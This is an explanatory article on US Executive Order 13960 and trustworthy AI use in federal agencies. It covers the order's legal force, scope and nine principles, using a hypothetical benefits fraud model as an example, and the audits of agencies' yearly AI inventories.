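# Executive Order 13960: the US principles for trustworthy AI in the federal government

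## What the order is, where it came from and whom it binds

*Executive Order 13960* (2020) governs how civilian agencies of the US government design, develop, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump signed it on 3 December 2020 under the title "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", and the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal, published it five days later. The order sets nine principles for agency AI and requires each agency to compile a yearly inventory of its AI use cases, the specific scenarios in which it uses or plans to use AI to support its mission, inform its decisions or benefit the public.

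The White House's short public summary, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, groups the order's contents under four actions: the principles, a common policy for putting them into practice, the inventories, and two measures to bring more AI experts into government. The common policy was to come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies.

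### Legal force

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. No statute gives the president a general power to issue one (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service), but lawyers widely accept that the power exists. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Executive Order 13960 opens by invoking the Constitution and the laws in general, without naming a statute. It directs agencies and affects software companies only indirectly, through the terms on which agencies buy the companies' products.

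Section 10 further limits those commands by requiring agencies to carry out the order consistently with existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also preserves any authority that a statute gives an agency. The order therefore cannot override a statute, and it provides no money for testing, documentation or staff.

Executive orders remain in effect after the president who signed them leaves office, until a court strikes them down or someone with the power to do so changes or revokes them. A later president can normally revoke one immediately, without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors post notices about union membership. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that in 2009. Congress can make a policy more durable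 by writing it into a statute, as it did for the AI inventories in December 2022.

Revoking an order can also leave the status of agencies' earlier work under it unresolved. When Trump began his second term in 2025, he revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, and a further order had to start a review of those policies.

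Under section 10(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials. A person who believes an agency has broken one of the nine principles cannot sue on that ground. Such clauses are common, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied a similar one in *Mark Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (2024). Moyar, a former official, wanted the records behind decisions about his security clearance and based his claim on a 1995 executive order. The judges held that the 1995 order gave him no enforceable right, and that he could not get one through the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which people usually challenge agency decisions, or by requesting a court order compelling officials to act.

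Unlike Executive Order 13960, the 1995 order also contained a sentence limiting its purpose to the internal management of the executive branch, and the judges relied on both provisions. The difference probably matters little, since the judges also quoted an earlier ruling that an executive order is not "law" for the purposes of the Constitution or the APA.

The D.C. Circuit sent Moyar's case back because the lower court had not considered whether the Defense Department's own rules, written to implement the order, might be enforceable even though the order was not. It did not decide that they were. By the same reasoning, an agency that turned the AI principles into binding rules might expose itself to suits under those rules.

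In *Judicial Review of Agency Noncompliance with Presidential Administrative Orders*, Sirkovich argues that judges reviewing an agency's decision under the APA should treat a breach of a presidential directive as persuasive evidence that the decision was arbitrary. He discusses orders on how agencies write regulations, and he concedes that courts generally try to set such arguments aside. For now, pressure to comply with Executive Order 13960 has to come from the president, OMB, Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

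### Origins and aims

The order was the second on AI in Trump's first term. The first, *Executive Order 13859*, launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019. It dealt mainly with research funding, access to federal data and computing power, technical standards, the workforce and the regulation of private AI. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investments in AI reflected this focus. The government's own use of AI was secondary, but one of the initiative's five guiding principles was to foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties and privacy in its application.

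The national security agencies were the first to write rules for themselves. On 24 February 2020, after 15 months of consultation by an advisory board, the Department of Defense announced five ethical principles in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, followed on 23 July with a set of principles and a longer ethics framework, announced in *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). Executive Order 13960 cites these documents and extends the approach to the rest of the executive branch.

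Trump signed the order a month after losing the 2020 election and 48 days before Biden took office, so most of the work of carrying it out fell to Biden's administration.

The order aims to increase federal agencies' use of AI and to build public trust in it. Its opening section lists ways agencies were already using AI in 2020, including fraud detection, weather modeling, predictive maintenance and checking solicitations for compliance with regulations, and encourages them to continue where appropriate. The Trump administration argued that the adoption and acceptance of AI "will depend significantly on public trust", and that agencies "must therefore" use AI in ways that foster confidence and protect privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and American values.

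On this reasoning, agencies need safeguards to use AI more widely, because people who distrust an agency's AI will resist it. The 2019 order makes a similar claim. Order 13960 offers no evidence for it and does not say what an agency should do when the aims diverge, for example with a system that works well but the public dislikes, or one that nobody outside the agency has heard of.

### Which agencies the order covers

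Section 8 takes its definition of "agency" from Title 44 of the U.S. Code, the part of federal law on public printing and documents. The definition covers executive departments, military departments, government corporations and other establishments in the executive branch, including the Executive Office of the President. It excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, such as laboratories doing national defense research. It also does not cover Congress, the courts or state governments.

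From this group the order removes three sets of bodies:

- The Department of Defense, which had its own principles.
- Agencies and agency components whose functions lie wholly within the intelligence community. The word "wholly" matters, because an office that does some intelligence work and some other work stays inside the order.
- Independent regulatory agencies, which U.S. Code lists by name. They include the Federal Reserve Board, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with any similar agency that a statute designates as independent.

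The third exclusion is broad. Several of these regulators supervise industries that use AI heavily, but the order does not govern the regulators' own use of AI.

### Which AI the order covers

For the meaning of "AI", section 9 points to section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, a defense policy law. Stanford Law School describes the provision as five definitions, and a system needs to meet only one of them. In plainer words they are:

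1. A system that carries out tasks in changing, unpredictable conditions with little human supervision, or that learns from experience and gets better as it receives data.
2. A system, whether software, hardware or something else, that handles tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perceiving, thinking, planning, communicating or moving things.
3. A system meant to think or behave as a person does, a group in which the statute places neural networks and cognitive architectures.
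4. A collection of methods for approximating a cognitive task, machine learning among them.
5. A system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals through perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communication, decisions and action.

The list covers both old statistical fraud detectors and modern chatbots, but it is vague about simpler software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 civilian agencies, classes tax-preparation software that follows expert-written rules as "first wave" AI, but whether preparing a tax return requires human-like thinking is a matter of opinion. The order uses the statute only "as a reference point" and leaves OMB to add definitions as the technology changes.

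The order applies only to AI that meets its definition and serves at least one of three purposes: advancing an agency's mission, improving its decisions or providing the public with a specified benefit. It covers new and existing systems, AI that stands alone or is embedded in a larger system, and AI built by the agency or by a third party on its behalf. It also covers procurement, the data used in training and outputs that support decisions.

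Three kinds of AI remain outside even at a covered agency:

- AI used in defense or national security systems, in whole or in part. The agency may itself determine that a system belongs here, and other national security guidelines then apply.
- AI embedded in common commercial products, "such as word processors or map navigation systems". Agencies must still obey the law on matters such as privacy and civil rights when they use them.
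- AI research and development, although the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government applications.

### Four cases at the boundary

The order does not bind the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because Title 44 names it as an independent regulatory agency. GAO treated the commission as exempt and did not fault it for having no AI inventory. The commission reported that it had no AI uses, and it voluntarily appointed a responsible AI official.

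A writing assistant built into an ordinary word processor is AI under the statutory definition, but it falls under the exclusion for common commercial products. The exclusion covers the product and doesn't mention the task, so on a literal reading the order would not apply even if an employee used the assistant to draft a letter refusing someone's application. The order has no test for when a product is "common", and its two examples predate general-purpose chatbots in office software. An agency that bought the same language model separately and adapted it to its own casework would have a much weaker claim to the exclusion.

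Research is harder to classify, particularly at an agency like NASA, whose mission is largely scientific. The order does not apply when NASA engineers train an experimental model to find out whether a method works, because that is research and development. But if a planetary rover uses a finished model to pick out rock specimens, there is a strong case that the order applies despite the scientific purpose, because the AI is advancing the agency's mission. GAO found that NASA and eight other agencies had mistakenly included research uses in their inventories. State Department officials said they listed theirs because they expected the projects to move from research into use.

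The order covers a vendor's model that a federal agency uses to decide who receives a benefit, because the model supports decisions, the agency procured it, and section 9 contains no exception for private developers. The agency has to apply the nine principles and list the system, unless the use is too sensitive to list. The order does not apply if a state agency runs the program, even with federal money, because a state agency is not an "agency" under Title 44. In either case, an applicant wrongly denied a benefit because of the model cannot sue under the order. Any claim would have to rest on the Constitution, a statute or a regulation.

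### Who had to do what, and by when

The principles are short and general, and under section 2 OMB is to turn them into working policy through "common policy guidance". Existing OMB policies on information technology continue to apply to AI where they are consistent with the principles, and OMB must consider updating its circulars and memoranda to address what is new about AI. It must also take account of voluntary technical standards developed with industry.

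The Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), made up of the agencies' technology chiefs, sets the criteria and format for the inventories and helps coordinate their exchange between agencies. Within each agency, one or more designated officials coordinate the work and approve plans to fix or retire AI that does not comply.

The order set several one-off deadlines, counted from the day of signature.

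| Time limit | Date | Responsible body | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 January 2021 | Each covered agency | Name the official or officials responsible for implementing the principles |
| 45 days | 17 January 2021 | CIO Council | Publish a list of interagency bodies that agencies may join |
| 45 days | 17 January 2021 | Office of Personnel Management | List federal job-rotation programs and work out how they could spread AI expertise |
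| 60 days | 1 February 2021 | CIO Council | Publish the criteria and format for the inventories |
| 90 days | 3 March 2021 | General Services Administration | Create an AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which brings outside experts into agencies for fixed terms |
| 180 days | 1 June 2021 | OMB | Post a public roadmap of the AI guidance it intended to write or revise |

Only the 30-day and 45-day deadlines fell before Biden's inauguration on 20 January 2021. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, also had to deliver a report with recommendations within 180 days of finishing its list of rotation programs.

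Most of this work ran late. The General Services Administration, which runs the fellowship, told GAO that it had already set up the AI track in March 2020, nine months before the order. The CIO Council's inventory guidance is dated October 2021, eight months after the deadline. This delayed the inventories too, because agencies had 180 days after the guidance was completed to prepare their first ones. OMB had no roadmap that GAO could credit until October 2023. The Office of Personnel Management had produced neither its list nor its report by September 2023, more than two and a half years after the list was due. Its officials said they first had to define AI work and the skills it required, and they gave no date for finishing.

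## The nine principles and what each requires

Section 3 of the order opens by stating that agencies "shall adhere" to the principles when they design, develop, acquire or use AI, then lists them under the letters (a) to (i). Section 2 is softer. It makes it national policy for agencies to "be guided by" the principles, and the White House summary repeats that phrase.

The wording of each principle affects how much it requires of agencies. In the Federal Register text, five of the nine principles state that agencies "shall ensure" a result, while one states only that they "shall seek opportunities". Two sentences use "should", which normally marks a recommendation. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent practicable" let an agency do less if it has a reason.

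To see what the wording means in practice, suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits buys a model from a private vendor. The model scores every new claim, and investigators check the highest-scoring claims for fraud before the agency pays them. The vendor trained the model on past claims from a single state, where investigators found fraud in 40 of every 100 claims the model ranked highest. The agency now uses the model nationwide but has not tested it in any other state.

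### Law, purpose and accuracy

Principle (a), "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values", requires an agency's use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution and other applicable laws and policies, including those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies already had to obey the law, so this adds no new rule, but it makes a breach of the law a breach of the order too. The agency must also show "due respect for our Nation's values", which the order does not define. The agency using the fraud model would violate the principle if it fed the model medical records that a privacy statute barred it from using. If the model only flags more claims from poor counties, compliance depends on whether a law forbids that.

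Principle (b), "purposeful and performance-driven", contains the weakest command. It requires agencies to seek opportunities to use AI where the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks" and where they can assess and manage those risks. This fits the order's aim of spreading AI but, read literally, forbids uses that fail this test only by implication.

For the fraud model, the agency would have to weigh the money saved against the harm to honest claimants whose payments arrive late. To do that, it needs to know how often the model is wrong outside the original state. Suppose a trial elsewhere found fraud in only 10 of every 100 top-ranked claims. Investigators would then delay payments to 90 honest people to catch 10 dishonest ones. Some officials would accept that and others would not, and the word "significantly" is too vague to settle the disagreement.

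The clearest breach is of principle (c), which requires agencies to ensure that they apply AI consistently with "the use cases for which that AI was trained" and that the use is "accurate, reliable, and effective". The principle does not qualify either requirement. The agency could argue that the vendor trained the model to rank disability claims for fraud and that the agency uses it to do so. A critic would answer that other states have different hospitals, employers and kinds of fraud, so ranking their claims is a different use. The text supports either reading. The accuracy requirement is harder to dispute, because an agency that has never tested the model outside one state has not ensured that it is accurate in others, even if it turns out to work well.

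### Security, understanding and records

Principle (d), "safe, secure, and resilient", is also a "shall ensure" duty. It includes resilience against "adversarial manipulation", meaning deliberate attempts to fool the system. Fraud detection attracts such attempts because people who file false claims benefit from learning which phrases in a doctor's letter lower the score. Nobody can tell whether the agency complies until the agency has tried to deceive its own model, and it would have to repeat the test once fraudsters had adapted.

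Principle (e) requires the workings and results of an agency's AI to be "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate". Here the experts are the agency's statisticians and disability specialists, and the users are its investigators. If the vendor supplies only a score and treats the rest as a trade secret, an investigator cannot tell whether a claim ranks high because of a forged document or because of the claimant's ZIP code. The agency would then probably be in breach, although "sufficiently" leaves room to argue about how much explanation is enough. The claimant counts, if at all, as one of the "others", and the agency decides whether it is appropriate to give that person an explanation.

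Principle (f), "responsible and traceable", combines two firm duties with a weaker one. Agencies shall ensure that human roles are clearly defined, understood and assigned, and that they use AI for its intended purposes. They "should" also document the design, purchase and use of AI, with relevant inputs and outputs, "as appropriate and to the extent practicable". The disability agency must therefore settle who decides whether to investigate a flagged claim, but has much more freedom over whether to keep the score and the data behind it. If staff began refusing claims simply because the score was high, the agency would breach the duty to use AI for its intended purposes, because it bought the model to direct investigators, not to decide claims.

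### Monitoring, disclosure and accountability

Principle (g), "regularly monitored", requires agencies to test their AI against all the principles, not only for accuracy, but sets no interval or method. The disability agency has run no tests since it extended the model to the whole country. If this continues, it will breach the principle on any reading of "regularly". Agencies "should" also keep some means of replacing, disconnecting or switching off AI whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use or with the order. A contract that gave the agency no way to suspend the model would be poor practice, but not a clear violation, because the wording is only "should". Section 5 is firmer and directs agencies to fix or retire AI that does not comply.

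Principle (h), "transparent", concerns disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders, including the Congress and the public". It differs from "understandable". Investigators might understand the fraud model perfectly while the public did not know that it existed. The agency could also publish all the code and still leave everyone, including its own staff, unable to work out why a particular claim ranked high. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, also separates the two ideas. NIST's draft *Crosswalk*, a table that matches the order's terms to those of NIST's own AI risk framework, places "understandable" beside "explainable and interpretable" and groups "transparent" with "accountable".

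Disclosure can also conflict with security. Publishing the signals that raise a claim's score would help fraudsters and weaken the resilience that principle (d) requires. Principle (h) partly addresses this by requiring disclosure only "to the extent practicable" and in line with laws that protect privacy and sensitive law enforcement information. The agency could probably keep the signals secret while revealing that the model exists, what it is for, where its training data came from and how often it errs in each state. But the order sets no minimum for disclosure and appoints nobody outside the agency to check whether secrecy is necessary.

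Principle (i), "accountable", requires agencies to implement and enforce appropriate safeguards, to "monitor, audit, and document compliance" with them, and to train all staff responsible for designing, developing, acquiring or using AI. Traceability, by contrast, means being able to reconstruct a particular decision, including who acted and on what data and output. With good records, the disability agency could explain why it investigated one claimant and still breach principle (i), because nobody had audited the controls on the system as a whole. The training duty covers the contracting officers who bought the model. Better training might have prompted them to ask where the vendor's data came from.

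### What the principles leave out

These duties govern what agencies do with AI and don't prescribe how a model should behave, such as which requests it should refuse or how it should answer a disputed question. The same fraud model could comply when used in the state that supplied its training data and breach the order everywhere else, with no change to its code. Later federal rules for language models do address the content of outputs. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on a Pentagon memo to its buyers that supports Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

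The order has no principle on fairness or bias. NIST's table pairs its category of fairness and harmful bias with the order's "lawful" and "responsible" principles, and pairs privacy with "lawful" alone. The order therefore covers unlawful discrimination, but it may not cover bias that harms people without breaking a law. Suppose a fraud ring in the original state had worked through rural clinics, so that the model ranks rural claimants higher everywhere. Civil rights law does not generally prohibit discrimination against people for living in rural areas. The model would fail the accuracy principle if rural claims elsewhere were no more likely to be fraudulent than others. If they were slightly more likely to be, the model might pass, and honest rural claimants would bear most of the delays.

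On 17 November 2020, 16 days before Trump signed the order, OMB issued a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) notes that "fairness and non-discrimination" was one of the memorandum's ten principles. The order, which covers the government's own AI, omits those words without explaining why.

The order also does not require agencies to tell people that AI has affected them or to give them a right of appeal. A claimant who is denied benefits may be able to appeal under ordinary benefits law, but one whose payment is only late may never learn that a model caused the delay. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 2022 White House document, does include "notice and explanation". In a discussion of Medicare, the Federation of American Scientists argues that federal guidance on issues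 such as risk assessment and recourse affects whether people experience AI as a helpful tool or "an unaccountable gatekeeper". The lack of notice and appeal requirements is hard to reconcile with the order's premise that the adoption of AI depends on public trust.

The order also sets no maximum error rate, testing schedule or ratio of benefit to risk. This gap is easier to defend, because a single threshold would make little sense across weather forecasts, cybersecurity alerts and benefit claims.

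### Comparison with the defense and intelligence principles

Both sets of principles that preceded the order deal with bias. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists the Department of Defense's principles as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. One of the Intelligence Community's six principles is "objective and equitable".

| Subject | Executive Order 13960 | Defense Department | Intelligence agencies |
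|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | No separate principle | "Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | "Affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias" |
| Human judgment | Agencies must define and assign human roles | Staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | Human judgment tempers the technology, especially where constitutional rights are at stake |
| Switching AI off | Agencies "should" have the means | The department "will" design AI so that it can disengage or deactivate it | No separate principle |
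| Disclosure to the public | Required, to the extent practicable | No separate principle | "Appropriate transparency", within the bounds of security and law |

The order is stronger than the intelligence principles on openness, as expected for civilian agencies. It is weaker on bias and human judgment, even though civilian agencies make many of the decisions about benefits, taxes and immigration that affect ordinary people. Principle (f) requires an agency to define who does what, but it does not require a person to make the decision.

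A Department of Defense (2021) memorandum to senior leaders extends the defense principles to AI for "warfighting and business applications", so they also cover office work. Formally, then, a model that checked military travel expenses for fraud had to meet a bias principle, while the disability model in a civilian agency did not.

The status of "equitable" at the Pentagon is now uncertain. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed Department of War, announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. Yet in October 2026 GAO still described the department's approach as implementing its ethical principles.

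### The objection from vagueness

Critics had already objected to AI principles in general before Trump signed the order. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that commitments to fairness or human dignity are too abstract to guide action. People can sincerely accept the same term but draw opposite practical conclusions from it, and their disagreement surfaces only when someone has to build a system. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of the research literature, also lists vagueness and excessive generality among the obstacles to using such principles.

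Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, where broad principles have had real influence. Medicine has a shared aim in the patient's welfare, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and sanctions for those who break the rules. He argues that AI development lacks all four. His point about a shared aim has less force against federal agencies than against companies, and he allows that a commitment to public service may be implicit in public institutions. His points about methods and sanctions apply in full to agencies. He cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless the organization builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. No court will enforce the order's principles, so that work falls to the agencies and those who oversee them.

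The objection is strongest against phrases like "our Nation's values" and "sufficiently understandable", because two honest auditors could apply them to the fraud model and reach opposite results. It is much weaker against other parts of the text, because an auditor can check whether the agency assigned responsibility for the model, trained the people who bought it, and tested it outside the original state.

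Defenders of the order can reply that section 4 leaves the detail to OMB's guidance and existing technology policies, and to voluntary technical standards. On this view, the order sets aims that fit every agency, while more specialized documents provide the tests for meeting them. *President Issues Executive Order Regulating Some Government Uses of AI* (2020), a notice the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published six days after the signing, also pointed out that OMB had to develop the guidance for compliance.

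General principles can also serve as the starting point for an audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are vague, but proposes that before an organization deploys a system, its internal auditors ask how the system might fail to meet each principle the organization has declared. For the fraud model, auditors could draw a random sample of claims from every state, have investigators assess them without seeing the scores, and compare the results with the model's ranking. That would give the auditors a way to measure performance on principle (c), though someone would still have to decide what result was good enough.

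The Defense Department's experience gives an idea of how much work this takes. Its 2021 memorandum added six tenets to the five principles and called for a detailed plan within 150 days. The plan, published in 2022, had 64 lines of effort. Four years later, GAO still found problems with collaboration and staffing.

For civilian agencies, the reply's weakness is that the guidance came late. OMB's roadmap was more than two years overdue, and mandatory risk practices came only in a 2024 memorandum, which OMB later withdrew and replaced (*One Bad NOFO?*, 2025). Lawrence and colleagues, who checked progress in late 2022, concluded that vague mandates and shortages of staff, expertise and leadership had hindered compliance. They also found that agencies more often carried out provisions of the 2019 and 2020 orders that set a deadline for a specific product. In those first years each agency had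 to choose its own passing standard, so two agencies with the same model and test results could have reached opposite conclusions without either misreading the order.

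## The yearly inventories of AI uses and how well agencies complied

Outsiders can check the inventories more easily than the principles. Section 5 requires each agency to list its AI uses every year, determine whether the AI it already operates complies with the order, and fix or retire any that does not. If everyone had used the full time allowed, the first round would have run as follows.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
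|---|---|---|
| The CIO Council publishes the format | 60 days after signature | 1 February 2021 |
| The agency completes its inventory and, as part of it, reviews AI in operation | 180 days after the format | 31 July 2021 |
| The agency shares the inventory with other agencies | 60 days after the inventory | 29 September 2021 |
| The agency adopts plans to fix or retire non-compliant AI | 120 days after the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
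| The agency publishes the inventory | 120 days after the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| The agency carries out the plans | 180 days after approval | 27 May 2022 |

The last step is less binding than the others, because agencies need only "strive" to complete it with the resources they have. They are required to share and publish their inventories only as far as is practical and legal. The inventories cover current and planned uses, except classified or sensitive ones.

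The disability agency with the untested fraud model would list the model in its inventory and, during the review, find that nobody had measured its accuracy outside one state. It would then have 120 days to adopt a plan to either test and correct the model or switch it off. The public might never see the plan, because the order requires agencies to publish the inventory but not the review or the plan.

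With the format delayed until October 2021, the CIO Council told agencies to post their lists by March 2022.

### What an entry contains

The 2021 format covered only the name of the use, the agency and office, a contact, a summary, the life-cycle stage, and whether to withhold the entry from the public, according to GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has 23 fields that may apply to any use, plus nine for fully deployed high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a consequential decision or action.

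A 2025 entry for the fraud model would give its stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired), the problem it addresses, its expected benefits, its outputs and the vendor's name. The agency would also have to state whether the model involves personal information and which demographic variables it uses, and describe the data behind it. That description might be the most useful part, since it should show that every claim in the training data came from one state. The entry has no field for how often the model is wrong. If the agency classed the model as high-impact, it would answer further questions on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals, mostly by choosing from a menu.

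The 2023 inventory format included a question about whether each use was consistent with the order. The 2025 format omits it, so the inventory no longer covers the review that section 5 requires.

Agencies may leave a use off the public list if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB rejects several reasons for withholding a use, including that the public never deals with the system and that disclosure would embarrass the agency.

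An agency can certify that it has any of 20 common uses instead of writing an entry for each. These include transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, generating code, managing help-desk tickets, running cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by face recognition. The agency must still report a common use individually if it is high-impact.

Two of the 20, AI tools in word processors and route planning with map applications, match the order's examples of exempt commercial products. OMB includes them because the later statute does not let agencies omit them entirely. Agencies must still cover a word processor's writing assistant in the inventory, though probably only as part of a one-line certification.

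### The first audits

Lawrence and colleagues searched for the inventories between late October and mid-November 2022 and released their findings that December. They began with a directory of 278 federal agencies and removed the exempt ones, which left 220. For each agency, they looked at the web address where the inventory was supposed to be, searched the general web and the agency's site, and checked the government's AI.gov library.

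| Group of agencies | Number | Without a public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All, counting sub-agencies separately | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| All, counting only parent agencies | 78 | 61 (78%) |
| Large parent agencies | 37 | 21 (57%) |
| Large parent agencies with known AI uses | 23 | 11 (48%) |

The 76% figure overstates the failure, because many small agencies may have had no AI to list and the guidance did not specify whether to announce that. The 2025 guidance requires an agency without AI to notify OMB and post a notice. The last row is better evidence because an earlier study had already found AI at those 23 agencies, so a lack of AI could not explain a missing inventory. The paper's text gives the number of these agencies that had published inventories as 11, which differs by one from the table.

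Published inventories had gaps too. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the Traveler Verification Service, which its agency Customs and Border Protection uses to match travelers' faces against stored images. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, because the agency had published six privacy assessments of its border biometrics and built a website about the technology. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, although a fourth office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

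The same researchers checked 45 duties in the 2019 and 2020 orders and the AI in Government Act, a law on federal AI use passed in December 2020. Their paper gives different figures for the share they could verify as fulfilled: fewer than 40% in the abstract, "11 of 45 requirements, or roughly 27 percent" in the text, and 16% in a table. The table's headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" appear to be swapped. It shows two-thirds of the duties in the AI in Government Act as implemented, but according to the text, agencies missed all four of that law's deadlines, which would be two-thirds of six duties. If the headings are corrected, the percentages correspond to 12 duties fulfilled (27%), seven not fulfilled (16%) and 26 unknown (58%).

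Two of the 16 duties in Executive Order 13960 were fulfilled, two were not, and the researchers could not establish the status of the other 12. They relied on public evidence, so agencies may have done more than they disclosed.

Besides shortages of staff and expertise, Lawrence and colleagues consider the possibility that agencies gave the order low priority because a departing president had signed it. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the study came out, which suggests that some could have complied sooner if pressed.

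GAO, which had better access, compared the inventories that agencies sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022 with the CIO Council's format. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported a total of 1,241 uses, of which 888 were public. GAO counted the other 353 as undisclosed, but some may not have been secret, because it included uses for which the agency had left the question about release blank. Almost half of the 1,241 uses were only planned, and about 200 were in operation.

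Only five of the 20 agencies supplied complete information for every use. Thirteen omitted required items, and nine made up their own life-cycle stages. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) entered "FDA approved" as a stage, and its officials said that the official choices did not fit and there was no "other" option. The inventories also included 277 research uses that did not belong, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

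GAO also asked for each agency's plan for updating its inventory and for fixing or retiring AI that broke the order. At least eight of the 20 agencies had no such plan, among them the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had partial plans, and at least nine agencies had complete ones. The ratings do not cover whether any agency then fixed or retired a system.

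Compliance with the staffing duties was little better. By July 2023 the Office of Personnel Management had identified the skills that AI jobs require, but it had not created or updated a job category for AI work, estimated how many AI staff each agency had, or forecast how many each would need. Its officials argued that a single category would not suit work that spans many occupations. The objection is fair, but without the estimates nobody could tell whether agencies had enough qualified people to review their AI.

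### The 2025 inventories

OMB originally wanted the 2025 inventories by 4 November and public versions by 2 December, according to internal guidance that FedScoop obtained. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB moved the dates to 22 December 2025 and 28 January 2026. Some agencies were still late, including EPA, whose *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February.

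OMB released the combined list on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that it contains 3,611 uses, 1,818 of which agencies had deployed or piloted. OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 cycle by early December. NASA's *AI Inventory* page mentions a submission "for 2026", but this is probably the 2025 list, labelled with the year NASA posted it.

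### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms and helps them win federal contracts, published its first inventory on 12 March 2026. It had used AI since at least 2021, when it adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* describes how the agency went five years without a public inventory.

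From 2021 to 2023, SBA officials believed they had nothing to report, because they had asked only the chief information officer's staff. GAO's 2023 audit recorded the agency as having no AI uses. In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions. In March 2025 the agency paused all its AI. The inventory it eventually published lists seven uses, all at an early stage.

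GAO recommended that the SBA write procedures for the inventory and make clear who is responsible for it, and the SBA agreed. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found further problems. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

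FedScoop also describes a $300,000 fraud-prevention contract that the SBA signed with the software company Palantir in January 2026. If that contract is the missing pilot, it is less clear that the SBA should have listed it, because the agency signed it after the December deadline for submitting the 2025 inventory. But the rules also cover AI that an agency is still acquiring. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect AI uses from across the agency.

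The case shows that with any self-reported inventory, an agency can sincerely report that it has no AI if it does not ask its own offices. Large agencies face the same problem. GAO recommended that the Internal Revenue Service check the quality of its inventory entries and clarify its internal instructions so that the list would include every use.

### Why the counts mislead

GovExec (2026) reported that federal AI uses rose by 105% in 2025, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%. Both start from the same 2025 list, but GovExec compares it with the first 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' figure is better because it is consistent with the corrected 2024 total of 2,133.

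Even 69% overstates the growth in AI use, mainly because of NASA. The agency reported 390 uses for 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the latest jump came from changes in reporting, particularly the inclusion of research uses, and not from any major change in how the agency used AI. The earlier fall probably had a similar cause, since GAO had criticized NASA for listing research in 2022. The 2025 rules still exclude basic and applied research, but not research meant to produce a particular application for the agency. Much of NASA's work could be classified either way.

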